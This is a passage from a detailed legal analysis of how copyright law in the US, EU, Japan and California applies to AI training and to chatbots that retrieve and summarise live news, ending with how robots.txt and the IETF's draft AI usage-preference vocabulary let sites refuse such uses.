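The publishers' remaining argument about harm is that retrieval deprives them of licence fees. The Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth, and OpenAI has signed agreements with Axel Springer and News Corp that allow ChatGPT to display their content. But the law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market, and that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses. A publisher's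 contract may well include live access to paywalled articles or a promise not to sue, in which case part of the fee pays for something other than permission to copy.

The precedents on lost fees divide along the same line as before. The Google Books court gave no weight to lost fees for snippets, because the snippets showed too little protected text for an owner to charge for. The TVEyes court counted them, because clients were plainly willing to pay for clips and Fox was entitled to sell them. A fee for displaying long passages in a chatbot is an ordinary copyright licence fee. Whether a publisher can charge for answers that contain only facts depends on whether the copying behind them needed permission, so the existence of such fees can't show that it did.

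### When a summary infringes

A summary can infringe copyright without repeating a sentence from the original. The owner must show that the summary is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original, which include the wording and, within limits, the selection and arrangement of material. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, so an AI answer based on the New York Times article "Snow Fall" can report that an avalanche at Tunnel Creek killed three skiers in February 2012. The answer might infringe if it followed the article scene by scene, in the same order and with the writer's comparisons lightly reworded.

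In April 2025, early in the present litigation, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT produced abridgements of its articles. The examples were short bullet-point lists that differed from the originals in style, length and sentence structure. He reasoned, as quoted in OpenAI's brief, that works are not substantially similar when "their only similarity concerns general or underlying facts and ideas".

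In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, reached a different result in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. A group of publishers that included The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian had sued Cohere, a Canadian developer whose Command models can answer from retrieved pages. They submitted 75 sample outputs and said that 50 contained verbatim copies and 25 mixed verbatim text with close paraphrase. Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the part of the claim about what the publishers called substitutive summaries, which it compared to the bullet points that Stein had found harmless. She refused because the samples went well beyond reciting facts and a jury could find that they copied the publishers' expression.

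The two decisions are compatible. Stein held that no reasonable jury could find the particular bare lists of bullet points before him similar enough. Cohere's summaries were flowing text that stayed close to the articles, and McMahon held only that a jury might find them similar enough, so the publishers could proceed with their claim.

In October 2025, Stein let the authors' claim over ChatGPT's summaries of novels proceed, although OpenAI had compared them to the news summaries he had already cleared (Loeb & Loeb, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). A detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* conveyed the plot, characters and themes, all of which George R. R. Martin had invented. The equivalent elements of a news report are mostly facts, so a summariser can safely take much more from a newspaper than from a novel.

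*Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), an older case about news, is less favourable to OpenAI, although OpenAI cites it for the rule that anyone may restate facts. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles. The appeals court in New York agreed that the facts were free to use and found that two of the abstracts did not infringe. It found that most of the others did, because they were close to direct translations that kept the articles' structure and much of their phrasing. It rejected the fair use defence, even though Comline's customers wanted information, just as ChatGPT's users do.

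None of these cases supplies a measurement, but the Times and the Daily News group propose one for the copies that OpenAI and Microsoft took in. They limit their motion to articles for which the companies' copy contains at least 80% of the three-word sequences and a matching run of 16 words. This threshold works well for finding a stored article, but a close paraphrase could fail it completely and still infringe, so a judge or jury has to read summaries alongside the originals.

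Whether an answer is too similar to its source is also a separate question from whether the copying behind it was lawful. A system might copy a whole article, extract one date and give a lawful answer, but its operator would still need fair use or a licence for the internal copy. OpenAI draws this distinction in arguing its case on training, noting that a claim about any particular output would require its own analysis. Likewise, a finding in favour of Browse's internal excerpts would not protect an answer that reproduced three paragraphs.

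### The Copyright Office's view of retrieval

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, addressed retrieval in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It found that copying occurs when an operator builds a database of documents for the system to search, or fetches them from elsewhere, and again when the system uses the retrieved material in an answer. It considered retrieval less likely than training to be transformative when the purpose of the retrieval is to produce summaries or abridged versions of the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than links.

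The Copyright Office reasoned that a model with an article in its context can follow the text closely, so it is more likely to produce protected expression than a model working only from its weights. The Office also saw a greater danger that such answers would replace the original. It did not condemn retrieval itself, and under its approach a system that used documents to find and link to sources would fare better than one that abridged them.

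The report has limited authority because the Office released it only as a prepublication version and judges are free to disagree with it. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* notes that the later Department of Justice brief covers only training, so the brief does not contradict the report on this point. OpenAI therefore has the executive branch's support for training its models but not for Browse.

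### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity sells an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes a reply with numbered links. Because the product depends on retrieval, the suits against Perplexity involve less argument about training than the case before Stein. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued in October 2024. They allege that Perplexity copies their articles into an index and then reproduces or closely summarises them, and they quote its invitation to users to "skip the links". In August 2025 the New York court ruled on where Perplexity could face trial, refusing to dismiss the suit or move it to California. The New York Times filed its own suit in December 2025, and CNN has also sued. As of early December 2026, none of the three suits seems to have produced a ruling on fair use.

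Besides OpenAI's points about facts and links, Perplexity argues that it is not liable for answers its system produces automatically. This argument relies on the rule that direct infringement requires volitional conduct, meaning the defendant must have done something that closely caused the copying, not merely owned the machine. For example, the owner of a shop with self-service photocopiers doesn't infringe just because a customer copies a book.

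The leading decision in New York is the 2008 case that also dealt with the 1.2-second buffer. The cable company Cablevision let subscribers record programmes on its central servers. The court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the recording, even though Cablevision owned and ran the equipment. Perplexity can argue that a user who asks a question is like the subscriber who pressed the button, and that no employee decides what an answer contains.

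The comparison fails in one important respect, because Cablevision's subscribers chose the programme. Someone who asks Perplexity about a merger usually names no article, so Perplexity's software selects the sources and passages and writes the text. In a 2014 dissent about Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television to subscribers, Justice Antonin Scalia similarly contrasted a copy shop, where customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the content it offers. An answer engine has features of both, but in choosing its material it is closer to video on demand. Perplexity's argument is stronger when a user pastes in an article's address and asks for the full text, because that user has chosen the work and asked for it to be copied.

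Even if Perplexity's argument succeeded completely, the company could still be liable for its index. It collects those pages before anyone asks about them, so users can't have made the copies. If Perplexity won on automated answers, other chatbot companies could use the same argument for their outputs, and publishers would have to sue users or prove that the company was responsible for what its users did. The more a system selects what to read, as agents do, the harder it is to argue that the user makes the copies.

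### Whether a ruling on training would decide retrieval

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked Stein to rule differently on ChatGPT's training and its retrieval of web pages. Rijo (2026) describes the foundation's October brief, which supports neither party, in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT is probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. It also argues that scraping a page should not count as a copyright "use", which would remove the publishers' claims about acquisition and leave the court to judge what a company does with the page afterwards.

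Wikimedia has a stake in this distinction. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under a licence that requires credit and the same open terms for adapted versions. Those conditions bind only people who need permission, so if retrieval is fair use, a chatbot can draw on Wikipedia's articles without meeting them. The usual defence of training supports the distinction regardless of Wikimedia's interest in it. Training takes a little from each of a huge number of works, whereas retrieval takes a particular article for what it says and uses it to answer a question about the same subject.

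OpenAI could therefore win on training and still lose on grounded answers. How much a win on training helped with grounded answers would depend on Stein's reasons. If he approved training because it finds general patterns in language, his reasoning would hardly apply to Browse, which doesn't look for patterns. If he held that satisfying a demand for facts is never a harm that copyright recognises, OpenAI could use that holding to defend both. Its outside support is mainly for training. On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 friendly briefs. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that all of them back fair use for AI training and that OpenAI left Wikimedia out.

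If AI companies lost on training, the ruling would also apply only partly to retrieval. Market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria favoured, concerns a trained model flooding the market with new works, and it has little bearing on a system that gives one reader a cited answer. If Judge Stein instead found that the models serve the same purpose as newspapers and compete with them, retrieval would be harder to defend than training, because it competes with the current edition.

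A ruling on retrieval would not settle training either. If Stein clears Browse because it extracts facts from limited excerpts and links to the source, that reasoning would not cover training, which uses whole articles and gives no links. OpenAI would still have to defend training on other grounds, including how it obtained the articles. The 1.8 million Times articles in its research corpus came under a licence for non-commercial work, a problem that does not arise with a page fetched from the open web. The Ross case has already involved a system that retrieved court opinions lawfully even though its training infringed.

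Sag argues in his brief that courts should measure how transformative training is by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. Evidence about what ordinary users receive would then be central to the defence of training. Many of the answers users now receive draw on a search, so a court would have to decide whether a grounded answer that copies an article counts against the model or only against the retrieval system. The better view is that it counts only against the retrieval system, because the model could not have produced the text without the page.

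The effect of a retrieval ruling on damages depends on the ruling on training. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement, and the publishers want every article to count as a work. Their experts say that OpenAI and Microsoft used 6.3 million articles in training, so damages would be at least $4.7 billion if all of them qualified. But an owner collects only one such award per work in a case, however many times the defendant infringed it. If OpenAI had unlawfully used an article in training, a second finding about Browse would therefore not add another award, though it could influence the amount. If training is fair use, the copies made by retrieval could be the only basis for an award.

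## Statutes on mining and disclosure: the EU, Japan and California

US judges decide fair use case by case. EU and Japanese statutes permit copying for automated analysis, but whether they also permit retrieval depends on wording that legislators adopted in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could search the web. The EU and California have since required developers to publish information about their training data, but these newer laws barely cover content that a model retrieves while answering.

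### The EU's exceptions for mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders can't refuse, even by contract. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use in a suitable way, such as by machine-readable means for material on the open web. Commercial AI developers therefore rely on Article 4, which lets them keep their copies only as long as the mining requires.

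Both articles permit copying a work but not making it available to the public. An answer that shows protected text to a user therefore needs another justification, even if Article 4 covers every copy made to produce it.

Retrieval arguably counts as mining because the definition covers any analytical technique and does not limit the kind of information that may result. A system that computes embeddings for a million articles and finds the ten closest to a question is plainly analysing text. An operator could also argue that extracting a date or a casualty figure from each article generates information.

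On the other hand, a system that summarises one article passes on what the journalist wrote and discovers nothing by analysis. If that were mining, a company could abridge newspapers for profit as long as software did the work. EU law also limits all copyright exceptions through the three-step test, which allows an exception only in special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Answering questions about today's news is much closer to a newspaper's normal business than adjusting a model's weights is. It seems best to treat the steps separately, because building and searching an index fits the definition of mining well, while fetching a page to retell it fits badly.

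If fetching isn't mining, the operator may still be able to rely on an older EU exception for temporary copies. It covers a copy that is transient or incidental, forms an essential part of a technical process, enables a lawful use and has no economic significance of its own. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied it to the copies a browser makes when someone reads a web page.

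The court had been stricter in *Infopaq* (2009), which concerned a media-monitoring firm that scanned newspapers and printed each search term with the five words on either side. The court held that these 11 words could be a protected part of an article, and that a printout wasn't transient. IP Stars, a legal publication, cites the decision as support for treating even a chatbot's invisible internal copies as infringing. A page that a chatbot fetches and promptly discards resembles the browser's copy, whereas a page kept in a log or shared cache is more like the printout.

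### Like Company v. Google

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice on its first generative AI case (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinion doesn't bind the judges. The judges have begun deliberating but do not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Like Company runs free, ad-funded Hungarian news sites. It says that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company relies on Article 15 of the 2019 directive and doesn't claim copyright in the articles. Article 15 gives press publishers based in the EU a separate right to control how online services use their publications. The right expires two years after the end of the year of publication and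 doesn't cover links, individual words or very short extracts.

The company argues that Gemini's answers go beyond such extracts and replace visits to its sites. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright* reports Google's reply that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles but generates new text from probabilities. This is a reasonable defence to the training claim but hard to reconcile with grounding.

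Like Company's main example is a July 2023 article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, its answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. According to Rijo, Szpunar doubts that this answer infringes. Invented details can't be copies, so an accurate summary that stays close to the article's wording is legally riskier than an inaccurate one.

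The Hungarian court asked two questions about training, and Szpunar advises the judges not to answer them. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training isn't an online use of a press publication. For completeness, he adds that training does involve copying and that Article 4 generally permits it. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, Szpunar says this permission doesn't cover developers who use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, break through technical protection or ignore a rightholder's valid refusal. He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they won't decide whether training is legal.

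The Advocate General wants the court to rule on retrieval, which he considers an online use of the articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out his test. The publisher's right protects the way an article expresses the news but not the facts in it. A chatbot can infringe that right by gaining access unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or by reusing the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If such answers appear systematically, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public. Neither kind of infringement depends on whether retrieval counts as mining.

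Under this test, a chatbot that bypassed a paywall could infringe even if its answer contained only facts. For freely accessible pages, the test is closer to US law, which also leaves facts free to use and considers whether an answer replaces the source. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. That would make it difficult for an answer engine to argue, as Perplexity does in New York, that its system produces the answers automatically.

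Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly consent to chatbots using them, much as OpenAI argues about Browse. Szpunar rejects this because the same bots may collect pages for both search and chatbots, so a site that blocks them may become harder to find in search. He took a related view on 19 November in a case about Belgian law, saying that a service that reuses an article already online performs an act of its own, which is subject to the publisher's right (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

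Commentators disagree about how far the publishers' right extends. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article that Google funded, that retrieved summaries fall outside the right if they paraphrase and keep to very short extracts. Szpunar's test would usually lead to the same result for a one-sentence answer. A paraphrase of several paragraphs could fail it, because he doesn't accept that rewording alone makes an answer lawful.

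Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the economics in Szpunar's opinion and counts 34 points that make assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar writes that publishers would have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news and publishers can block scraping. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks scraping may lose its search traffic, while the chatbot can use another newspaper. The criticism is convincing because Szpunar himself relied on the risk of losing search traffic when he rejected implied consent. It weakens his claim to have balanced the two sides' interests, though a court could accept his distinction between facts and expression without accepting his economics.

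Much of the value of Advocate General Szpunar's written opinion is that it analyses training and retrieval separately and reaches different results for each. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a blog post from March 2026, complained that he had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably at the hearing. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the court to recognise that retrieved data doesn't generally form part of a model's learning.

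### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on text that a model reproduces from its weights. GEMA, which manages authors' rights in music, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA said that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics, and OpenAI said that the weights reflected only statistical patterns.

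Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce substantial parts of the lyrics almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output, but the court largely upheld GEMA's claims, including those for damages. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two acts of copying, one in the text memorised inside the model and one in its answers.

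Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Near that level, small differences greatly change the chance of reproducing a long passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99% and picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, it will produce a 100-token verse without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 0.003%. A model that assigns close to 100% to every correct token has therefore, in practice, stored the passage.

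OpenAI relied on the mining exceptions. The court accepted that they covered the copies made while preparing a dataset, but held that they did not cover training that left the lyrics in the model, because memorised lyrics serve no further analytical purpose. This conflicts with Szpunar's general view of training, though less so if the judgment concerns only works that a model has memorised. The experts in the New York case extracted text from only a small share of the articles they tested, so a rule confined to memorised works would leave most training lawful. It would still protect a famous song whose lyrics appear on thousands of pages.

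The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If ChatGPT had fetched the lyrics from a website instead, GEMA would have had no claim about the model's weights but could still have complained about the answers.

### Japan's two articles

Japan has separate rules for analysing works and for showing parts of them in search results. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. "Enjoy" here includes satisfying a reader's intellectual needs as well as giving pleasure. The article lists data analysis as an example. It normally covers training, because a developer who uses a novel to adjust a model's weights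 normally has no interest in the story.

The permission is generous to developers. Unlike the EU directive, it has no opt-out and doesn't require lawful access to the work, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). But it doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, for example if someone copies a database sold for AI training without paying for it.

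Article 47-5 covers services that search for information or analyse data and give people the results. These services may show parts of published works with the results if the use is incidental and minor. Whether it is minor depends on factors such as the proportion and amount of the work shown and the resolution of an image. The article also permits the copying needed to prepare such a service, so it fits an ordinary search engine that builds an index and shows snippets. The accompanying regulations require web search operators to respect standard signals used to refuse collection of a page. In Japan, a site's refusal therefore has a clearer statutory role in search than in training.

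In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published guidance on how both articles apply to AI. The guidance does not bind judges. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* explains that officials did not want to wait for court decisions to accumulate. Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* describes how experts deliberated over the guidance for months.

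Under the guidance, Article 30-4 can cover copying works into a searchable collection for RAG if the operator doesn't intend the answers to reproduce the works' creative expression. AXIES, a consortium of Japanese universities, cites later material from the agency that excludes RAG used to generate works similar to existing ones. Copying for that purpose falls outside Article 30-4 because the operator intends someone to enjoy the works' expression. The operator must then either rely on Article 47-5 and keep what it shows minor and incidental, or obtain permission.

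Article 47-5 covers chatbots less clearly than search engines. A snippet is incidental to the search result because it helps someone decide whether to open a page, whereas a chatbot's answer is often the whole result. A few quoted words beside a link could qualify, but an answer built mainly from one article's prose probably couldn't. In August 2025 the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued Perplexity in Tokyo over its use of their articles, and Japanese judges could use these cases to decide where the limit lies.

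### What developers must disclose in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put models capable of a wide range of tasks on the EU market. These duties apply whether or not anyone sues. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect refusals under Article 4 of the copyright directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

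The policy duty refers to copyright law in general, so in principle it could cover retrieval by a model's provider. What it required would depend partly on whether retrieval counts as mining, which is unsettled. If it does, the policy must include a way to respect refusals that cover retrieval. If it doesn't, Article 4 doesn't permit the provider's copies, so a publisher has no permission to withdraw and the provider needs another legal basis for copying.

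The summary duty is narrower. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers must give the size and types of their training data, in broad ranges, and information about public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. A provider that crawled the web must name its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The Commission's notes exclude material that a model uses as input in operation, such as through RAG, unless the model is learning from it.

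These summaries will seldom be enough for rightholders to check whether developers respect their refusals, although Szpunar, according to Cornelißen, suggests that rightholders can use them this way. A large newspaper may find its domain listed, but the summary doesn't show which articles the developer took or whether a refusal was in force at the time. A small local site may not appear at all, even if the developer copied every page.

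The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, has a chapter on copyright. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories promise that, when crawling for mining and model training, they will not circumvent paywalls, will exclude sites that authorities recognise as persistent pirates and will follow robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers which pages they may request. The chapter also requires safeguards against output that infringes copyright by reproducing training content. Read literally, this would cover copies of an article the model had memorised but not copies of one the chatbot had just fetched.

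### California's AB 2013

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems and services available to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.

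The legal definition of training is broader than the technical one. It includes testing and validating a system as well as fine-tuning it, so an article in a test set counts as training data. The definition doesn't cover pages that a finished system retrieves. Adding web search to a chatbot might be a substantial modification that requires new documentation, but the documentation would still describe only the training data.

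xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenged the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend it in March 2026. A description such as "licensed news archives" gives competitors much less than a full list of files would, but it also tells an individual journalist very little.

### A licensed model that reads live news

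Suppose a company trains a model only on licensed books and newspaper archives, then sells a chatbot that uses the model to answer questions about current events from live news pages. The company doesn't use those pages in later training. Its disclosures would describe the archives but not the pages that supply most of the chatbot's news.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | What it can leave out |
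|---|---|---|
| AI Act, copyright policy | Nothing to the public, though regulators may ask for the policy | The sites its chatbot reads |
| AI Act, training summary | The size range and types of training data, and that it has commercial licences | The licensors' names and every page retrieved |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter, if it signs | A contact point for complaints; publishing a summary of its policy is only encouraged | Which pages it retrieves and how often |
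| California's AB 2013 | The sources or owners of its datasets, their approximate size, and their licensed and copyrighted status | Every page retrieved |

The EU mining exceptions and Japan's two articles don't require the company to publish a data summary either. A news site could supply material for thousands of answers a day without appearing in any of these documents. If the company had crawled the same site once for training, the EU summary might have listed the site's domain.

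Article 53 places its duties on the model's provider, so a different company that rents the model and adds the search function takes on none merely by doing so. The provider may not know which pages its customer retrieves. If the provider later fine-tuned the model on its own chatbot's conversations, including the articles the chatbot fetched, it might disclose in the EU summary only that it had used conversations with its users. A publisher therefore couldn't tell from the summary that its articles had been used.

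### Regulating inputs or outputs

One response to this gap, which Google argued for in a June 2026 paper, is to regulate what comes out of AI systems instead of what goes in. A rule about outputs has the practical advantage of covering a copied paragraph whether it came from the weights or from a live page. A publisher can also compare an answer with its article, but it can't inspect a model's weights. Disclosing training data costs developers money and may help their competitors, and in the example of the licensed model it revealed almost nothing about the articles people were reading through the chatbot.

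Copyright's territorial limits are another reason to regulate outputs. A developer can train a model in a country with permissive law and then offer it elsewhere. An EU court may struggle to apply EU copyright law to training in California, but it can more easily apply that law to an answer Gemini gives a user in Budapest. The AI Act tries to reach foreign training indirectly, by imposing duties on any provider that puts a model on the EU market.

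In *Like Company*, Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had used the company's articles. Without disclosure, a publisher can't easily produce such evidence, and a developer could ignore refusals of mining with little risk as long as its model didn't repeat the text. Article 4 lets rightholders refuse mining whether or not any output resembles their work, and a rule that covered only outputs would take that choice away. It also wouldn't stop a developer from training on pirated books and filtering every quotation from its model's answers.

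Enforcing output rules also requires information that publishers lack. Szpunar's test for making articles available depends on whether a chatbot systematically reuses recognisable expression. A publisher can test a few hundred questions, but only the provider has logs of the answers given to millions of users. His test for unlawful access depends on how the system obtained a page, which may not be clear from the chatbot's answer.

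The case for disclosure is therefore at least as good for retrieval as for training, and disclosure should usually be easier. A system needs a page's address to fetch it, so a provider could count visits by domain and report how often its answers used each domain, without publishing users' questions. A news site could then see how much a chatbot relied on it, though finding close paraphrases would still require checking the answers.

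Belgium already has a limited duty that might be adapted to this purpose. Its 2022 law provides for negotiations between press publishers and online services, and requires the services to give publishers the information they need to work out a payment. In his November opinion on that law, Szpunar accepted such a duty if it covers only necessary information and publishers keep it confidential. He also said that the two sides must remain free not to agree. If the Court of Justice agrees with him that grounding is an online use of press articles, a publisher could argue that a chatbot's provider owes it figures on retrieval. The provider would give those figures to the publisher privately, so readers and researchers would still have no public record of the pages behind the answers.

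## How a site says no: robots.txt and usage preferences

EU law lets a rightholder use machine-readable means to refuse commercial mining, and Japan's rules for search operators refer to standard signals of refusal. The usual signal on the web is the robots.txt file. A site can use it to refuse a program access to a page, but not to allow a visit for one purpose and refuse it for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been drafting a vocabulary for distinguishing between purposes since early 2025. As of early December 2026, its working group has not reached consensus, and retrieval is the hardest part.

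### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised the method in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the current rules, which the IETF published in 2022 as RFC 9309. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and then lists the paths they may or may not request. A newspaper might publish this:

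```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2012/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has its own group and should stay away from the whole site. A crawler without its own group follows the one marked with an asterisk. Both rules in that group match the address of "Snow Fall", /archive/2012/snow-fall, and the longer rule applies. "/archive/2012/" has 14 characters and "/archive/" has 9, so the crawler may fetch the article.

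A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the newspaper changed GPTBot's rule to close only the recipe pages, GPTBot could collect the whole archive, including the parts the asterisk group closes. If the file is missing, a crawler may request anything, but if the server returns an error, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file, normally for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to take effect.

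The protocol does not enforce its rules. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" them and warn that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server still sends the page to any program that requests it, unless the site also uses a password or a network block. Operators choose the names their crawlers report, so a program that identifies itself as an ordinary browser avoids every rule written for a named crawler.

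Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, its rules would apply only to requests. Once a crawler has fetched "Snow Fall" with permission, the publisher cannot use the file to specify that the article may appear in search results but not in a training set. The file also doesn't cover copies elsewhere, such as a syndicated version on another newspaper's site or a page that an archive saved before the rules changed.

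### One name for each purpose

Developers worked around the gap by giving their programs different names for different purposes, so that a site could block one and allow another. The table shows the names and policies that five companies had published in their documentation by early 2026, plus one later change at Microsoft.

| Company | Training | Search | Requests by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot. Blocking it signals that the site's content should stay out of training | OAI-SearchBot. Blocking it keeps the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though plain links may still appear | ChatGPT-User. Robots.txt rules "may not apply" |
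| Anthropic | ClaudeBot. Blocking it excludes the site's future material from training | Claude-SearchBot. Blocking it may make the site less visible in Claude's search results | Claude-User. Obeys robots.txt |
| Google | Google-Extended. Covers training of Gemini models and also grounding in the Gemini apps | Googlebot | Several programs, such as Google-NotebookLM, that generally ignore robots.txt |
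| Microsoft | No separate crawler. NoArchive and NoCache tags inside a page restrict AI use until 1 March 2027 | Bingbot | Copilot draws on Bing's index |
| Perplexity | None. The company says it doesn't crawl to train foundation models | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User. Generally ignores robots.txt |

Four of the five companies either let a site refuse training through robots.txt or say they don't crawl for training data, while Microsoft has relied on tags in the page. The companies differ most over pages fetched at a user's request. Anthropic applies robots.txt to those requests, while the others that publish a policy treat them more like a person opening a page in a browser. Whether a program working for a user should have to obey robots.txt is a separate dispute about agents.

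Google-Extended is an exception because no crawler of that name visits any site. Googlebot fetches the page, and Google then checks the rules for Google-Extended to decide what it may do with the copy. Google is therefore already using the field for a crawler's name to let sites state a usage preference, meaning what may happen to a page after someone has fetched it. Google-Extended also covers both Gemini's training and grounding, which is one kind of retrieval, so a site can't use it to refuse training and accept grounding.

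Separate crawler names work only if the site owner knows them all. A new AI company can collect pages under a name that nobody has blocked yet, and a site that blocks unknown crawlers by default risks blocking a new search engine too.

### The IETF's three categories

The IETF's AI Preferences working group wants sites to state their preferences by use rather than by crawler. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use in version 08, from September 2026, which was still the latest version on 28 November. The document states that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus, in whole or in part.

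The first category, labelled `train-ai`, is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream, and the learned parameters are the weights, so the category includes fine-tuning. It excludes models used only for classifying, ranking or scoring, even if they also output explanations. A developer could therefore train a spam filter on a page marked `train-ai=n` without going against the preference.

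`ai-use` means giving an asset to a generative model as input when the user has not directly provided it. This covers most retrieval use, such as a chatbot that finds "Snow Fall" and answers from it. It doesn't cover a reader who uploads a saved copy and asks for a summary. The working group has not decided whether it covers a reader who pastes in the article's address. The definition also seems to exclude computing embeddings for a searchable collection, since an embedding model generates no content. The preference would apply later, when the system passed a stored passage to the chatbot.

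The `search` category covers applications whose main purpose is to select assets and direct people to them. Each result must link to the original location, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries don't qualify, but translated excerpts and excerpts read aloud do. Permission for search includes any processing inside the search application, even training AI models, as long as those models and their outputs are used only for that kind of search. Where search overlaps with the other two categories, the preference stated for `search` takes precedence.

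A site marks a category `y` or `n`, which software reads as allowed or disallowed. If the site leaves a category unmarked, its preference for that category is unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then do, so one company may treat a missing mark as permission and another as refusal.

The format is easy to get wrong. Writing `train-ai=no` leaves the preference unknown, because only the single letters `y` and `n` count. A capital letter in a label, as in `Train-AI=n`, makes the whole statement unreadable, so every preference in it becomes unknown. A site owner who makes either mistake may wrongly believe they have refused training.

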